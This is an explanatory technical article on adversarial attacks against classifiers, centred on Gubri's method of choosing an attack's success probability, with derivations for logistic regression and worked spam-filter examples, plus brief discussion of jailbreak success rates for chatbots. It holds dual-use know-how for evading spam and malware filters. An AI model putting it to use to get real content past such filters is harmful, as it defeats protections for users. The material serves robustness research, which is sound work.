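# Choosing the success probability of an adversarial attack, compared with fixed perturbation budgets

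## Perturbation budgets and what counts as success

An adversarial attack alters an input to a machine-learning model so that the model gets it wrong. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. An attacker might slightly change a spam email so that the classifier labels it legitimate, although a person would still recognize it as spam. Most attacks have one of two objectives. Some fix how large the change may be and cause as much error as they can within that limit, while others look for the smallest change that fools one particular model. Gubri (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression*, proposed a third, in which the attacker chooses a probability of success beforehand and looks for the smallest change that reaches it.

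The two standard attack objectives are about equally old. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks, traces early work to 1988 and attacks on spam filters to 2004. It credits two groups with showing independently in 2013 that gradient-based optimisation produces adversarial inputs for neural networks. Szegedy's group, which coined the term "adversarial example", minimised the size of the change to the input. Biggio's group looked for inputs that the classifier would misclassify with maximum confidence. This difference matters a good deal when the attacker does not know the model.

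### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers (for a greyscale image, the brightness of each pixel from 0 to 1), and computes a score $f_c(x)$ for every class $c$. It predicts the class with the highest score. In the notation of *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), an adversarial example for an input with correct class $y$ is an altered input $x' = x + \delta$ that stays within the permitted range and gives some class other than $y$ the highest score. The change $\delta$ is the perturbation. An attacker may aim for one particular wrong class (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong class. With only two classes, these are the same.

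A norm turns the list of changes into a single number, $\|\delta\|$. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, define the four norms in common use. The table applies them to two ways of altering a 28-by-28-pixel image.

| Norm | What it measures | All 784 pixels change by 0.1 | One pixel changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values that change | 784 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 | 1 |
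| ℓ2 | straight-line (Euclidean) distance | 2.8 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.1 | 1 |

Which perturbation is smallest therefore depends on the norm. The single bright pixel is the smaller change under the first three norms, but under ℓ∞ it is ten times as large as the other. For images, ℓ∞ is often preferred because, as Li and colleagues note, the ℓ2 distance accumulates over pixels and so grows with the resolution.

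Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and read the answers. The answers may include the scores or only the predicted label, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. The attacker may know the type of model and have data similar to the defender's, but doesn't know the trained parameters. Gubri's attacker is gray-box.

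### The two standard problems

Write $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct class. A fixed-budget attack solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell(y,\, x+\delta;\, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where the attacker sets the budget $\varepsilon$ in advance. A minimum-perturbation attack solves

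$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

In both cases, $x+\delta$ must remain a valid input. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) treat the two as different ways of resolving the same trade-off, in which a more confident error requires a larger perturbation.

Projected gradient steps are the standard way to solve the fixed-budget problem. The algorithm computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves the input a little that way, moves it back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the permitted region, and repeats. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, allowed 1,000 rounds and found that about a hundred were typically enough. If the loss is close to linear around $x$, one step is enough and has a closed form. Under ℓ2 it is a vector of length $\varepsilon$ along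 the gradient; under ℓ∞ every pixel changes by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. In either case, the attack uses the whole budget, even where a fraction of it would have produced an error.

The minimum-perturbation problem is harder. It is non-convex, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that it is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, so in practice attackers use heuristics. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, is a good example because it contains a fixed-budget attack inside it. FMN keeps a provisional budget $\varepsilon$ and alternates two moves:

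- It adjusts the budget. While the classifier is still right, $\varepsilon$ grows, at first by an estimate of the remaining distance to the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes). Once the classifier errs, $\varepsilon$ shrinks by a small percentage.
- It takes one projected gradient step within the current budget, towards a more confident error.

The point therefore moves back and forth across the boundary, by less and less as the percentage decays, and ends up almost on it. Croce and Hein's own attack ends in much the same place, after a short search along the line back to the original input removes any excess distance. Neither method guarantees the smallest possible distance, and Scionis and colleagues stress that the distance such a solver returns is only an upper bound on it.

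### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate. Cinà and colleagues write it, for a set $D$ of test inputs, as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbb{I}(d_x \le \varepsilon),$$

where $d_x$ is the size of the perturbation that fooled the model on input $x$, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is a share of inputs, and the attacker reads it off after the attack. Nobody chose it.

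The success rate depends on which inputs go into the denominator. Suppose a classifier is right on 920 of 1,000 test images, and an attack turns 460 of those 920 into errors. The success rate is 50% over the 920 images but 54% over all 1,000, because the 80 images the classifier already had wrong count as successes with a perturbation of size zero. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a study of transfer between defended systems, avoids counting such errors by using 500 samples that every system in the test got right before the attack. Its rates therefore describe only inputs that all of those systems classify correctly without an attack.

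In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse. They distinguish the measured success rate from the "attack success probability" it estimates, and argue that this probability has no definite meaning until one specifies the distribution of attack goals, the conditions of the attack and how single outcomes are combined into a total. With one known, deterministic classifier, a given altered image gets the same label every time, so its probability of success is either 0 or 1. The 54% in the example above therefore means 540 certain successes and 460 certain failures, not a 54% chance for each image.

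### Where a probability can come from

For a probability strictly between 0 and 1, something has to be random. There are four main candidates.

The attacker may not know which parameters the defender's training produced, and so treats them as a random draw. The same altered input then fools some of the classifiers the defender might have and fails on others. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) put this into practice with 102 networks of the same design, trained on the same small photographs. It crafted adversarial examples on two of the networks and tested them on the other hundred. The share of the hundred that an example fools estimates its success probability. If the attacker learns the defender's classifier exactly, the distribution shrinks to a single point, as Gubri observes, and the probability goes back to 0 or 1.

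The attacker may add random noise, in which case success can be a matter of probability even when the model is fully known. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks on real vision services, used a crude version of this method. It moved every input value up or down by 0.1 at random and tried again, up to 1,000 times, until one draw fooled the researchers' own model. The fraction of draws that work is a probability, and the attacker knows the distribution of the noise exactly because they chose it.

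The randomness in an attack's success may come from the input. An attacker can fix one perturbation before seeing any particular image, and NIST describes small "universal" perturbations that cause errors when added to most images. The success probability is then the chance that the perturbation causes an error on a randomly drawn image, and the ordinary success rate over a test set is its natural estimate.

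Finally, the system's outputs may be random, as with a chatbot that samples its words, so the same prompt can fail ninety times and then work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. A success rate over $K$ attempts counts the requests that worked at least once, so it is a poor guide to how often a single attempt works.

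These probabilities mean different things even when they are equal. A 90% chance over possible models can hold for one specific image, whereas a 90% chance over images leaves open whether any specific image will work. The attacker can also trust some of these probabilities more than others. The attacker controls the distribution of the noise but has to guess or estimate the distribution of the defender's unknown parameters, and the resulting probability can be no more reliable than that estimate.

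### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker who cannot see the defender's model can still train their own. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) gives the standard definitions. A surrogate is a model whose parameters the attacker can read and on which they craft the example. The target is the defender's model, and transferability is the tendency of examples crafted on the surrogate to cause errors on the target. In the strict form of this attack, the attacker does not query the target while preparing the example.

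*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported that more than 94% of the examples made to fool one logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, also fooled another. The researchers had tuned the attacks so that nearly every example fooled the model it was made for. Gubri starts instead with an example that only just fools its surrogate. If the altered input lies very close to the surrogate's boundary, a very small difference between the two models' coefficients is enough to make the attack fail.

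For example, suppose the surrogate assigns class 1 whenever $x_1 + x_2 - 1 > 0$, and the attacker starts from the input $(1, 1)$, which belongs to class 1. The nearest point on the boundary is $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the attacker moves the input 2% further than the boundary, to $(0.49, 0.49)$, the surrogate's score is −0.02 and the attack works on the surrogate. But suppose the defender's model, trained on other data, has a first coefficient of 1.05 instead of 1. Its score at the same point is +0.0045, so it still classifies the input correctly. If the attacker had moved the input 10% further than the boundary, to $(0.45, 0.45)$, both models would have misclassified it.

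How much further one has to go depends on how alike the two models are. Demontis and colleagues derive this for small perturbations, where the loss is roughly linear. An ℓ2 perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about

$$\varepsilon \cdot \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2 \cdot \cos\varphi,$$

where $\nabla_x \ell$ is the gradient of the target's loss and $\varphi$ the angle between the two models' gradients. At an angle of 60 degrees the cosine is one half, and the attacker needs twice the perturbation to do the damage that a direct attack on the target would do. In their experiments with handwritten eights and nines, surrogate and target learned from separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the cosine did track how much of the direct attack's effect survived the transfer. They chose maximum-confidence attacks throughout, on the ground that these transfer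 better than minimum-distance ones.

Distance past the boundary also appears in a formal guarantee. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) gives a lower bound of $1 - 2\bar\kappa/\gamma^2$ (or zero, if that is negative) on the probability that an example transfers to a randomly drawn target model. Here $\gamma$ is the example's margin, or how decisively it falls in the wrong class, and $\bar\kappa$ is an upper limit on the average discrepancy of the models in the draw. With $\bar\kappa = 0.02$, the bound is zero at a margin of 0.2 and 75% at a margin of 0.4. An example on the boundary has zero margin, so it has no guarantee for any value of $\bar\kappa$.

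The attack needs a margin on the target, though, and optimizing harder against the surrogate does not always produce one. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) compared a one-step gradient attack with an iterative one on malware detection, using a neural network as the surrogate and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) as the target. At a budget of 0.01, the one-step attack succeeded against the forest 18.9% of the time and the iterative attack 16.0%. The proposed explanation is that many small steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate's boundary that the target does not share. Chance in training the surrogate also affects the result. In the experiment with 102 networks, replacing a surrogate with one that differed only in the random choice of weights in training changed the outcome for about 20% of the examples.

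An attacker with a surrogate therefore needs some margin, but neither standard problem determines how much. The minimum-perturbation attack seeks no margin, while the fixed-budget attack uses whatever margin $\varepsilon$ allows, which may be too little for one input and several times more than another needs. Gubri defines an α-adversarial example as the smallest perturbation that succeeds with a chosen probability α, which lets the attacker solve for the margin.

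## Making success probability the constraint

Gubri's definition, from January 2018, keeps the objective of the minimum-perturbation attack but loosens its constraint. In the older attack, as Li and colleagues put it, the attempt "must" succeed against a given model. In the new one, it only has to succeed with probability at least α. The defender's unknown model enters the problem as a random draw:

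$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}\big(F(x+\delta;\theta)\ne y \;\big|\; F\sim\mathcal{D}_F,\ \theta\sim\mathcal{D}_\theta(F)\big)\ \ge\ \alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the defender's prediction function and $\theta$ denotes its parameters. The distributions $\mathcal{D}_F$ and $\mathcal{D}_\theta(F)$ represent what the attacker knows about each. The attacker chooses α between 0 and 1, and an input $x+\delta$ that solves the problem is an α-adversarial example.

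A chance constraint is a condition that must hold with at least a stated probability. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced the idea in 1959, and engineers and investors have since used it to plan under uncertainty. It had also been applied in machine learning before Gubri's definition, but for defense. Couellan and Jan (2017), in *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers*, discuss how to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible, on noisy data. The worst-case approach requires the boundary to be right for every position a noisy training point could take. The chance-constrained approach treats the points as random and only requires the defender to find a boundary that is right with a high enough probability. In Gubri's problem, the boundary is random instead, and the attacker moves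 the point.

### What the two distributions contain

The first distribution, $\mathcal{D}_F$, covers the type of model, its structure (such as the architecture of a neural network) and how it turns raw data into features. The second covers what determines the parameters of a given type of model: the training data, the estimation method, and settings such as the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. It depends on $F$ because different types of model have different parameters. Gubri suggests that an attacker could base the first distribution on industry practice for the task, and the second partly on how defenders usually search for good settings. The attacker could also estimate both from a surrogate, which makes most sense if they can query the defender's model.

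The probability in the constraint averages over both distributions. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 70% chance that the defender uses logistic regression and a 30% chance of a random forest. A perturbation that would fool 95% of the logistic regressions the defender might have trained, but only 40% of the forests, has a success probability of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 78.5%. To reach α = 0.9, the attacker needs a perturbation that works on at least two thirds of the forests, even if it works on every logistic regression.

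If the attacker knows the defender's model fully, a perturbation succeeds with probability either 0 or 1, so for any α above 0 the constraint becomes $f(x+\delta;\theta)\ne y$. This is the minimum-perturbation problem again, so a 99% success requirement needs no larger a perturbation than a 50% one.

The constraint compares the prediction with the correct class $y$, not with the defender's prediction for the unaltered input. So if the attacker believes the defender already misclassifies $x$ with probability α or more, the solution is to leave $x$ unchanged.

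To Gubri's knowledge, this is the first method that lets an attacker choose the probability of success directly. The definition is much broader than the method, which gives only an approximate solution and only for logistic regression. The method also assumes that the attacker knows everything about how the defender builds the model except the training data.

### A filter with an unknown threshold

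A one-dimensional example shows how the constraint works. A spam filter gives every email a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold $T$. The attacker's email scores 7, and $\|\delta\|$ is simply the number of points by which the attacker lowers the score. The attacker doesn't know $T$, but believes that it follows a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. After a reduction of δ the email gets through if $T \ge 7-\delta$, so

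$$\mathbb{P}(\text{success}) = \Phi(\delta - 2),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The obvious attack lowers the score to the expected threshold, which requires δ = 2 and succeeds half the time. For a success probability of α = 0.9, the attacker solves $\Phi(\delta-2)=0.9$, which gives δ = 2 + 1.28 = 3.28. For α = 0.99, δ = 2 + 2.33 = 4.33. The obvious attack leaves out the added margin of 1.28 or 2.33. Each extra percentage point of success above 50% also requires a larger increase in δ than the last. Going from 50% to 90% adds 1.28, and going from 90% to 99% adds another 1.04.

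The margin the attacker needs depends on their beliefs as well as on α. The table gives the cost under four sets of beliefs, all with an expected threshold of 5.

| α | Threshold known to be 5 | Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Mean 5 and standard deviation 1, shape unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.66 | 1.33 | 2.58 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.64 | 3.28 | 5 |
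| 0.99 | 2 | 3.16 | 4.33 | 11.95 |

When α is below 0.5, an attacker who is uncertain about a normally distributed threshold needs a smaller reduction than one who knows it. For a 25% chance of success, the attacker needs a reduction of 1.33 if the standard deviation is 1, but 2 if they know the threshold, because then no smaller reduction can work.

The last column is for an attacker who knows the mean and standard deviation of the threshold but not the shape of its distribution. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, a reduction of $2+\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ succeeds with probability at least α whatever the shape. Couellan and Jan describe a similar step for noisy training points, where a Chebyshev bound turns the chance constraint into an ordinary margin. At α = 0.99, the Chebyshev reduction is nearly three times as large as the one for a normal distribution. The reduction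 needed for a high α therefore depends on the far tail of the distribution, which is probably the part an attacker knows least about.

### Fixing the budget instead

The same attacker could start from the other end, with a budget, and ask for the highest probability of success within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{P}\big(F(x+\delta;\theta)\ne y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon.$$

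In the filter example, a budget of 2.5 gives a success probability of Φ(0.5), or 69%. An attacker who instead required a 69% success probability would need a budget of 2.5. Exchanging the objective and the constraint in this way is an old idea. *A perturbation view of level-set methods for convex optimization* (Estrin and Friedlander, 2020) gives the example of the circle, which is both the curve of fixed length that encloses the largest area and the shortest curve that encloses a fixed area.

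$A(\varepsilon)$ is the highest success probability within a budget ε, and $C(\alpha)$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches a success probability of α. *Variational properties of value functions* (Aravkin, Burke and Friedlander, 2012) proves a general theorem about when two such functions are inverses. For attacks, the theorem requires that the fixed-budget problem has a solution at ε and that every solution uses the whole budget. Then $C(A(\varepsilon))=\varepsilon$, and the two problems have the same solutions when $\alpha = A(\varepsilon)$.

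A solution of the fixed-budget problem reaches the probability $A(\varepsilon)$ with a perturbation of size ε, so $C(A(\varepsilon))$ is at most ε. If a smaller perturbation reached the same probability, it would also solve the fixed-budget problem while leaving part of the budget unused, which the condition rules out. The theorem doesn't require convexity, which matters because even $\Phi(\delta-2)$ is neither convex nor concave.

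In the filter example with a normal threshold, every further reduction raises the probability, so the condition holds for any budget. It fails where a larger budget doesn't raise the probability. If the attacker knows that the threshold is 5, a budget of 3 guarantees success, but a budget of 2 is already enough. Something similar happens on a smaller scale when the attacker represents their beliefs by a finite set of models. With ten equally likely networks, for example, the probability rises in steps of ten percentage points, so α = 0.81 has the same solutions as α = 0.9.

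When the two problems are inverses, the attacker can use one to solve the other. Aravkin and colleagues had this practical motive, since the exchanged problem is sometimes easier and one can solve it repeatedly while searching for the budget that gives the desired value. An attacker with a good fixed-budget attack could try a budget, estimate the probability of success, and raise or lower the budget accordingly. If the answer lies between 0 and 8, halving that range ten times locates it to within 0.01. But fixed-budget attacks on neural networks aren't guaranteed to find the best perturbation within the budget, so even with exact probability estimates the search gives only an upper bound on $C(\alpha)$.

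Fixed-budget attacks also tend to optimise something other than the probability of success. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same kind of beliefs about the defender's parameters, but minimises the average probability that the possible models assign to the correct class. Suppose there are two classes and three equally likely models. One perturbation lowers the probability of the correct class to 45% in all three models, and so fools them all. Another lowers it to 5% in two models but leaves it at 60% in the third. Minimising the average favours the second perturbation (23% against 45%), even though it fools only two of the three models.

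An attacker can also fix neither the perturbation budget nor the success probability. To help defenders anticipate attacks, *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker who maximises expected utility, including the cost of the attack. If getting past the filter is worth $G$ points of reduction, such an attacker maximises $G\,\Phi(\delta-2)-\delta$. The best $\delta$ is 3.28, the reduction for α = 0.9, when $G$ is 5.7, and 4.33, the reduction for α = 0.99, when $G$ is 37.5. Choosing α therefore implies a value for success, and that value is more than six times as high at 99% as at 90%.

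*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) simplifies the attacker's utility to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attacker then only minimises what they believe is the probability of getting caught. In the filter example, they would keep lowering the score indefinitely, so this version needs a fixed budget as a separate limit on the attack.

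### When no perturbation reaches α

Under the normal distribution, no finite reduction is certain to succeed, so α = 1 has no solution, although 99.9% requires a reduction of only 5.09. Limits on the input can also make lower values of α impossible to achieve. If the attacker can't lower the score below 4 without ruining the message, the highest possible probability is 84%, and α = 0.9 has no solution. Gubri ignores such limits for simplicity and lets every feature take any real value.

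Disagreement among the possible models can have the same effect. Suppose the attacker can change only the length of an email, and thinks the filter is equally likely to block everything over 100 words or everything under 200. No length passes both filters, so α can't exceed 0.5, however large the perturbation. In all these cases the attacker has to accept a lower α or find something else to change.

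There may also be no smallest perturbation even when α is achievable. If the attacker knows that the threshold is 5, and the filter also blocks scores of exactly 5, any reduction greater than 2 works but a reduction of exactly 2 does not. Estrin and Friedlander construct problems in which swapping the objective and constraint fails badly because a minimum is missing. The missing minimum hardly matters here, because an arbitrarily small reduction beyond 2 is enough.

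### Success probability and class confidence

For an attacker who works with a surrogate, the probability that an attack will succeed is quite different from the class probabilities a classifier usually gives, though the two are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues list the likelihood of success and the effect on the classifier's confidence as alternative measures of how useful an attack is.

Gubri warns against confusing the success probability with the surrogate's estimate of the probability that the altered email is spam. The estimate comes from a single model. The success probability is the share of the defender's possible models, weighted by how likely the attacker thinks each one is, that would label the email legitimate. For one spam email and a success probability of α = 0.95, the surrogate's estimate was about 1%, 2% or practically zero, depending on the method of fitting the surrogate,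 rather than 5%.

Before α was introduced, attackers usually raised confidence to make transfer more likely, and Demontis and colleagues chose maximum-confidence attacks for that reason. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) also prefer these attacks for testing a learning algorithm's security, and see minimum perturbations as a way to study its sensitivity. An attacker who raises the confidence knows that success has become more likely, but not how likely it is.

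Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how the confidence of adversarial examples affects how often they fool another network. Their attack sets confidence through κ, the minimum lead that the wrong class must have over every other class in the surrogate's raw scores. They trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on half of the training data, then crafted examples on one, the surrogate, and tested them on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. Against a second target, trained with defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The same κ can therefore give different probabilities of success against different targets, so an attacker who doesn't know the target can't convert κ into a probability.

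The link was even weaker on commercial vision services. In one comparison in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, raising κ from 60 to 200 did not improve transfer to Amazon's service. Part of the problem is that κ depends on the scale of the scores, and rescaling a network's parameters can increase all its scores without changing its predictions. When the researchers converted the scores to probabilities before measuring the lead, success rose almost linearly with the lead. However, they plotted success only relative to each service's average, so an attacker could use the lead to rank examples but would need to know the service's average success rate to get a probability.

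### What α is relative to

The probability α describes the attacker's beliefs. The defender has only one model, whose parameters Gubri calls "fixed but unknown". Gubri and colleagues later describe them as random from the attacker's "subjective view", because training starts from random weights and uses random batches of data. Suppose the actual filter's threshold is 3.5. The email that the attacker prepared for α = 0.9 scores 3.72, so the filter blocks it every time the attacker sends it.

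*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* argues that nobody can predict whether a given example will fool a given target without knowing the target's parameters. An attacker without that knowledge therefore can't be certain of success, but can still choose α, since this means deciding what odds to accept rather than predicting the outcome.

The odds change as the attacker learns more. Suppose they first try the smaller reduction of 2, and the filter blocks the email. They now know the threshold is below 5, and a 90% chance on the next attempt requires a reduction of 3.64 instead of 3.28.

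If the attacker's beliefs are wrong, a correct solution to the optimisation problem still gives the wrong success probability. Suppose the attacker is right that real filters' thresholds have a mean of 5, but their standard deviation is 2 instead of the assumed 1. The email for α = 0.9 then gets past 74% of filters, and the email for α = 0.99 gets past 88%, so the second email fails about twelve times as often as the attacker expected. The attacker can't detect this mistake from the optimisation and has to compare α with the attack's success rate on models like the defender's.

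## A formula for logistic regression and the tests of it

Logistic regression suits this kind of attack because statisticians know how its parameters vary from one training set to the next. The model computes a score $s$ by multiplying each feature of an input by a coefficient, summing the results, and adding a constant called the intercept. It converts the score into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the input belongs to class 1, and predicts class 1 if the score is above zero. The decision boundary is therefore a straight line for two features and a hyperplane for more.

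Gubri assumes that the attacker knows the defender's features, fitting method, and type and strength of regularisation. The attacker doesn't know the training data, and therefore doesn't know the coefficients, but has other data from the same source and trains a surrogate on it in the same way. Under the general definition, this means that the type of model is fixed and only its coefficients are random.

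Even so, an exact solution would require comparing every direction in which the attacker could change the input. Gubri replaces this with a simpler problem that has a closed-form answer. The attacker first finds a perturbation $\delta_0$ that takes the input to the surrogate's boundary, then keeps its direction and solves for the intensity λ by which to multiply $\delta_0$. Gubri calls this simplified problem suboptimal, and its solution can be much worse than the exact one.

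### From the boundary to the intensity

Let $s$ be the surrogate's score for the input $x$, and $w$ its coefficients without the intercept. Under the ℓ2 norm, the nearest point on the boundary is the orthogonal projection of $x$, so

$$\delta_0 = -\frac{s}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

Adding $\lambda\delta_0$ changes the surrogate's score from $s$ to $(1-\lambda)s$. At λ = 1 the input is on the boundary, and at λ = 2 it is on the other side, at its original distance from the boundary. The attacker could also take $\delta_0$ from any other attack on the surrogate.

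How far to go depends on how much the defender's coefficients could differ from the surrogate's. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, picks the coefficients that make the training labels most probable. With a large training set and a fixed number of features, these coefficients are approximately normal around the true values, with covariance matrix

$$V = (X^\top W X)^{-1}.$$

Each row of $X$ is a training input with a 1 in front for the intercept. The diagonal matrix $W$ contains $\pi(1-\pi)$ for each training example, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to class 1. An example with $\pi = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.25 and one with $\pi = 0.99$ has a weight of about 0.01, so the examples near the boundary do the most to reduce uncertainty in the coefficients.

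With L2 regularisation, the fitting method also penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. If $r$ is the strength of the penalty and $H = X^\top W X$, the covariance becomes

$$V = (H+2rI)^{-1}\,H\,(H+2rI)^{-1}.$$

The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, so they no longer centre on the true values. This bias matters little to the attacker as long as the defender's coefficients share it. However, it is important to keep $r$ in the formula. For linear regression, *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) proves that if the penalty is negligible relative to the sample size, the usual large-sample distribution is the same as without a penalty, and so does not reflect the trade-off between bias and variance.

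The attacker knows neither the centre of this distribution nor $V$. In Gubri's method, the attacker uses the surrogate's coefficients $\hat\beta_a$ as the centre and computes $V$ from the surrogate's training data and predicted probabilities.

The defender's score for the altered input is a weighted sum of approximately normal coefficients, so it is approximately normal too. Its mean is $(1-\lambda)s$. Its variance is

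$$v(\lambda) = (\tilde x+\lambda\tilde\delta_0)^\top V(\tilde x+\lambda\tilde\delta_0),$$

where $\tilde x$ is $x$ with a 1 in front and $\tilde\delta_0$ is $\delta_0$ with a 0 in front, since the attacker can't change the intercept. If the correct class is $y = 1$, the attack succeeds when the score is zero or less, which happens with probability

$$P(\lambda) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\lambda-1)\,s}{\sqrt{v(\lambda)}}\right).$$

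To reach α exactly, the attacker needs $(\lambda-1)s = z_\alpha\sqrt{v(\lambda)}$, where $z_\alpha=\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 1.28 for 90% and 1.64 for 95%. Squaring both sides removes the root and leaves a quadratic equation in λ:

$$\tilde x^\top A\tilde x + 2\lambda\,\tilde x^\top A\tilde\delta_0 + \lambda^2\,\tilde\delta_0^\top A\tilde\delta_0 = 0, \qquad A = \hat\beta_a\hat\beta_a^\top - z_\alpha^2 V.$$

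Squaring also loses the sign of $z_\alpha$, which is the only difference between $z_\alpha$ and $z_{1-\alpha}$. The quadratic can therefore have a root at which the attack succeeds with probability 1 − α, so the attacker has to check each root in the unsquared equation. If the correct class is $y = 0$, the attack needs a positive score, and the same derivation works with 1 − α in place of α.

As before, the attacker needs no perturbation (λ = 0) if the defender already misclassifies the unaltered input with probability α or more. If the surrogate misclassifies the input but the defender does so with probability less than α, λ is usually negative, because $\delta_0$ points back towards the correct side of the boundary and the attacker has to move the other way.

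### An example with one feature

Suppose there is one feature, and the surrogate has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Each has a variance of 0.25, and their errors are uncorrelated. The input is $x = 2$ and belongs to class 1. The surrogate's score is 2, its boundary is at 0, and $\delta_0 = -2$. The altered input is $2-2\lambda$, so

$$P(\lambda)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\lambda-2}{\sqrt{0.25+0.25\,(2\lambda-2)^2}}\right).$$

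| α | λ | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.42 | −0.83 |
| 0.95 | 1.72 | −1.45 |
| 0.97 | 2.38 | −2.77 |
| 0.977 | 8.35 | −14.7 |
| 0.99 | none | none |

For α = 0.9, the quadratic also has a root at λ = 0.58. This root is false because it leaves the input at 0.83, on the correct side of the surrogate's boundary, where the attack succeeds only 10% of the time.

The required perturbation rises steeply between 97% and 97.7% because the success probability has a ceiling. The attacker is uncertain about both the slope and the intercept, and the slope matters more the further the input moves. The estimated slope is two standard deviations above zero, so under the normal approximation there is a 2.3% chance that the defender's slope is negative, in which case moving the input to the left raises its score. No λ can therefore achieve a success probability above Φ(2), or 97.7%.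 Moving the input to the right doesn't help, because that lowers the score only if the slope is negative.

The same calculation applies with more features. As λ grows, the success probability approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|s|}{\sqrt{\tilde\delta_0^\top V\tilde\delta_0}}\right),$$

which is the probability that moving along $\delta_0$ changes the defender's score in the intended direction. An attacker can compute this limit before solving for λ.

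### When there are two valid intensities

Gubri says that if a solution $\lambda_\alpha$ exists, it is the only point where the success probability equals α, and therefore the smallest. This is true in the example above but not in general.

Suppose the intercept is −1 instead of 0 and the input is $x = 3$, with everything else unchanged. The surrogate's score is again 2 and $\delta_0$ is again −2, but the boundary is now at 1. The success probability is 50% at λ = 1, rises to 99.8% at λ = 2, and then falls towards 97.7%. For α = 0.99, the quadratic gives λ = 1.59 and λ = 4.24. Both satisfy the equation before squaring, so checking them against it eliminates neither. The right answer is 1.59, because the other root requires a perturbation 2.7 times as large for the same probability.

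The peak comes from the variance of the score across the possible models, which is smallest at $x = 0$ in this example. The variance is still falling when the input crosses the boundary at 1, and it rises again once the input passes 0. An attacker who went to $\lambda = 10$ would fail 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% at $\lambda = 2$. In general, for an input that the surrogate classifies correctly, the probability has such a peak whenever $v(\lambda)$ is still falling at $\lambda = 1$.

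Both roots can also be false. With an intercept of +1 and an input at 1, the variance rises as the input crosses the boundary, and the ceiling is again 97.7%. For α = 0.99 the quadratic still has two roots, 0.41 and −2.24, but the attack succeeds only 1% of the time at either root. A program should therefore discard false roots first and then take the remaining root closest to zero, if there is one.

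### The cost of fixing the direction

With several features, an attacker who meets a ceiling below α may find a higher one in another direction.

Suppose two features have estimated coefficients of 1, with variances of 0.04 for the first coefficient and 1 for the second. The intercept is 0 with a variance of 0.25, all the errors are uncorrelated, and the input is (1, 1). The projection changes both features equally, although the attacker knows much less about the effect of the second. Along this direction, α = 0.95 requires an ℓ2 perturbation of 2.48, and the success probability cannot exceed 97.5% however large the perturbation. An attacker who can choose the direction freely needs only 2.09 for 95%, and can reach 99% with about 2.47 by lowering the first feature by 2.18 and the second by 1.15.

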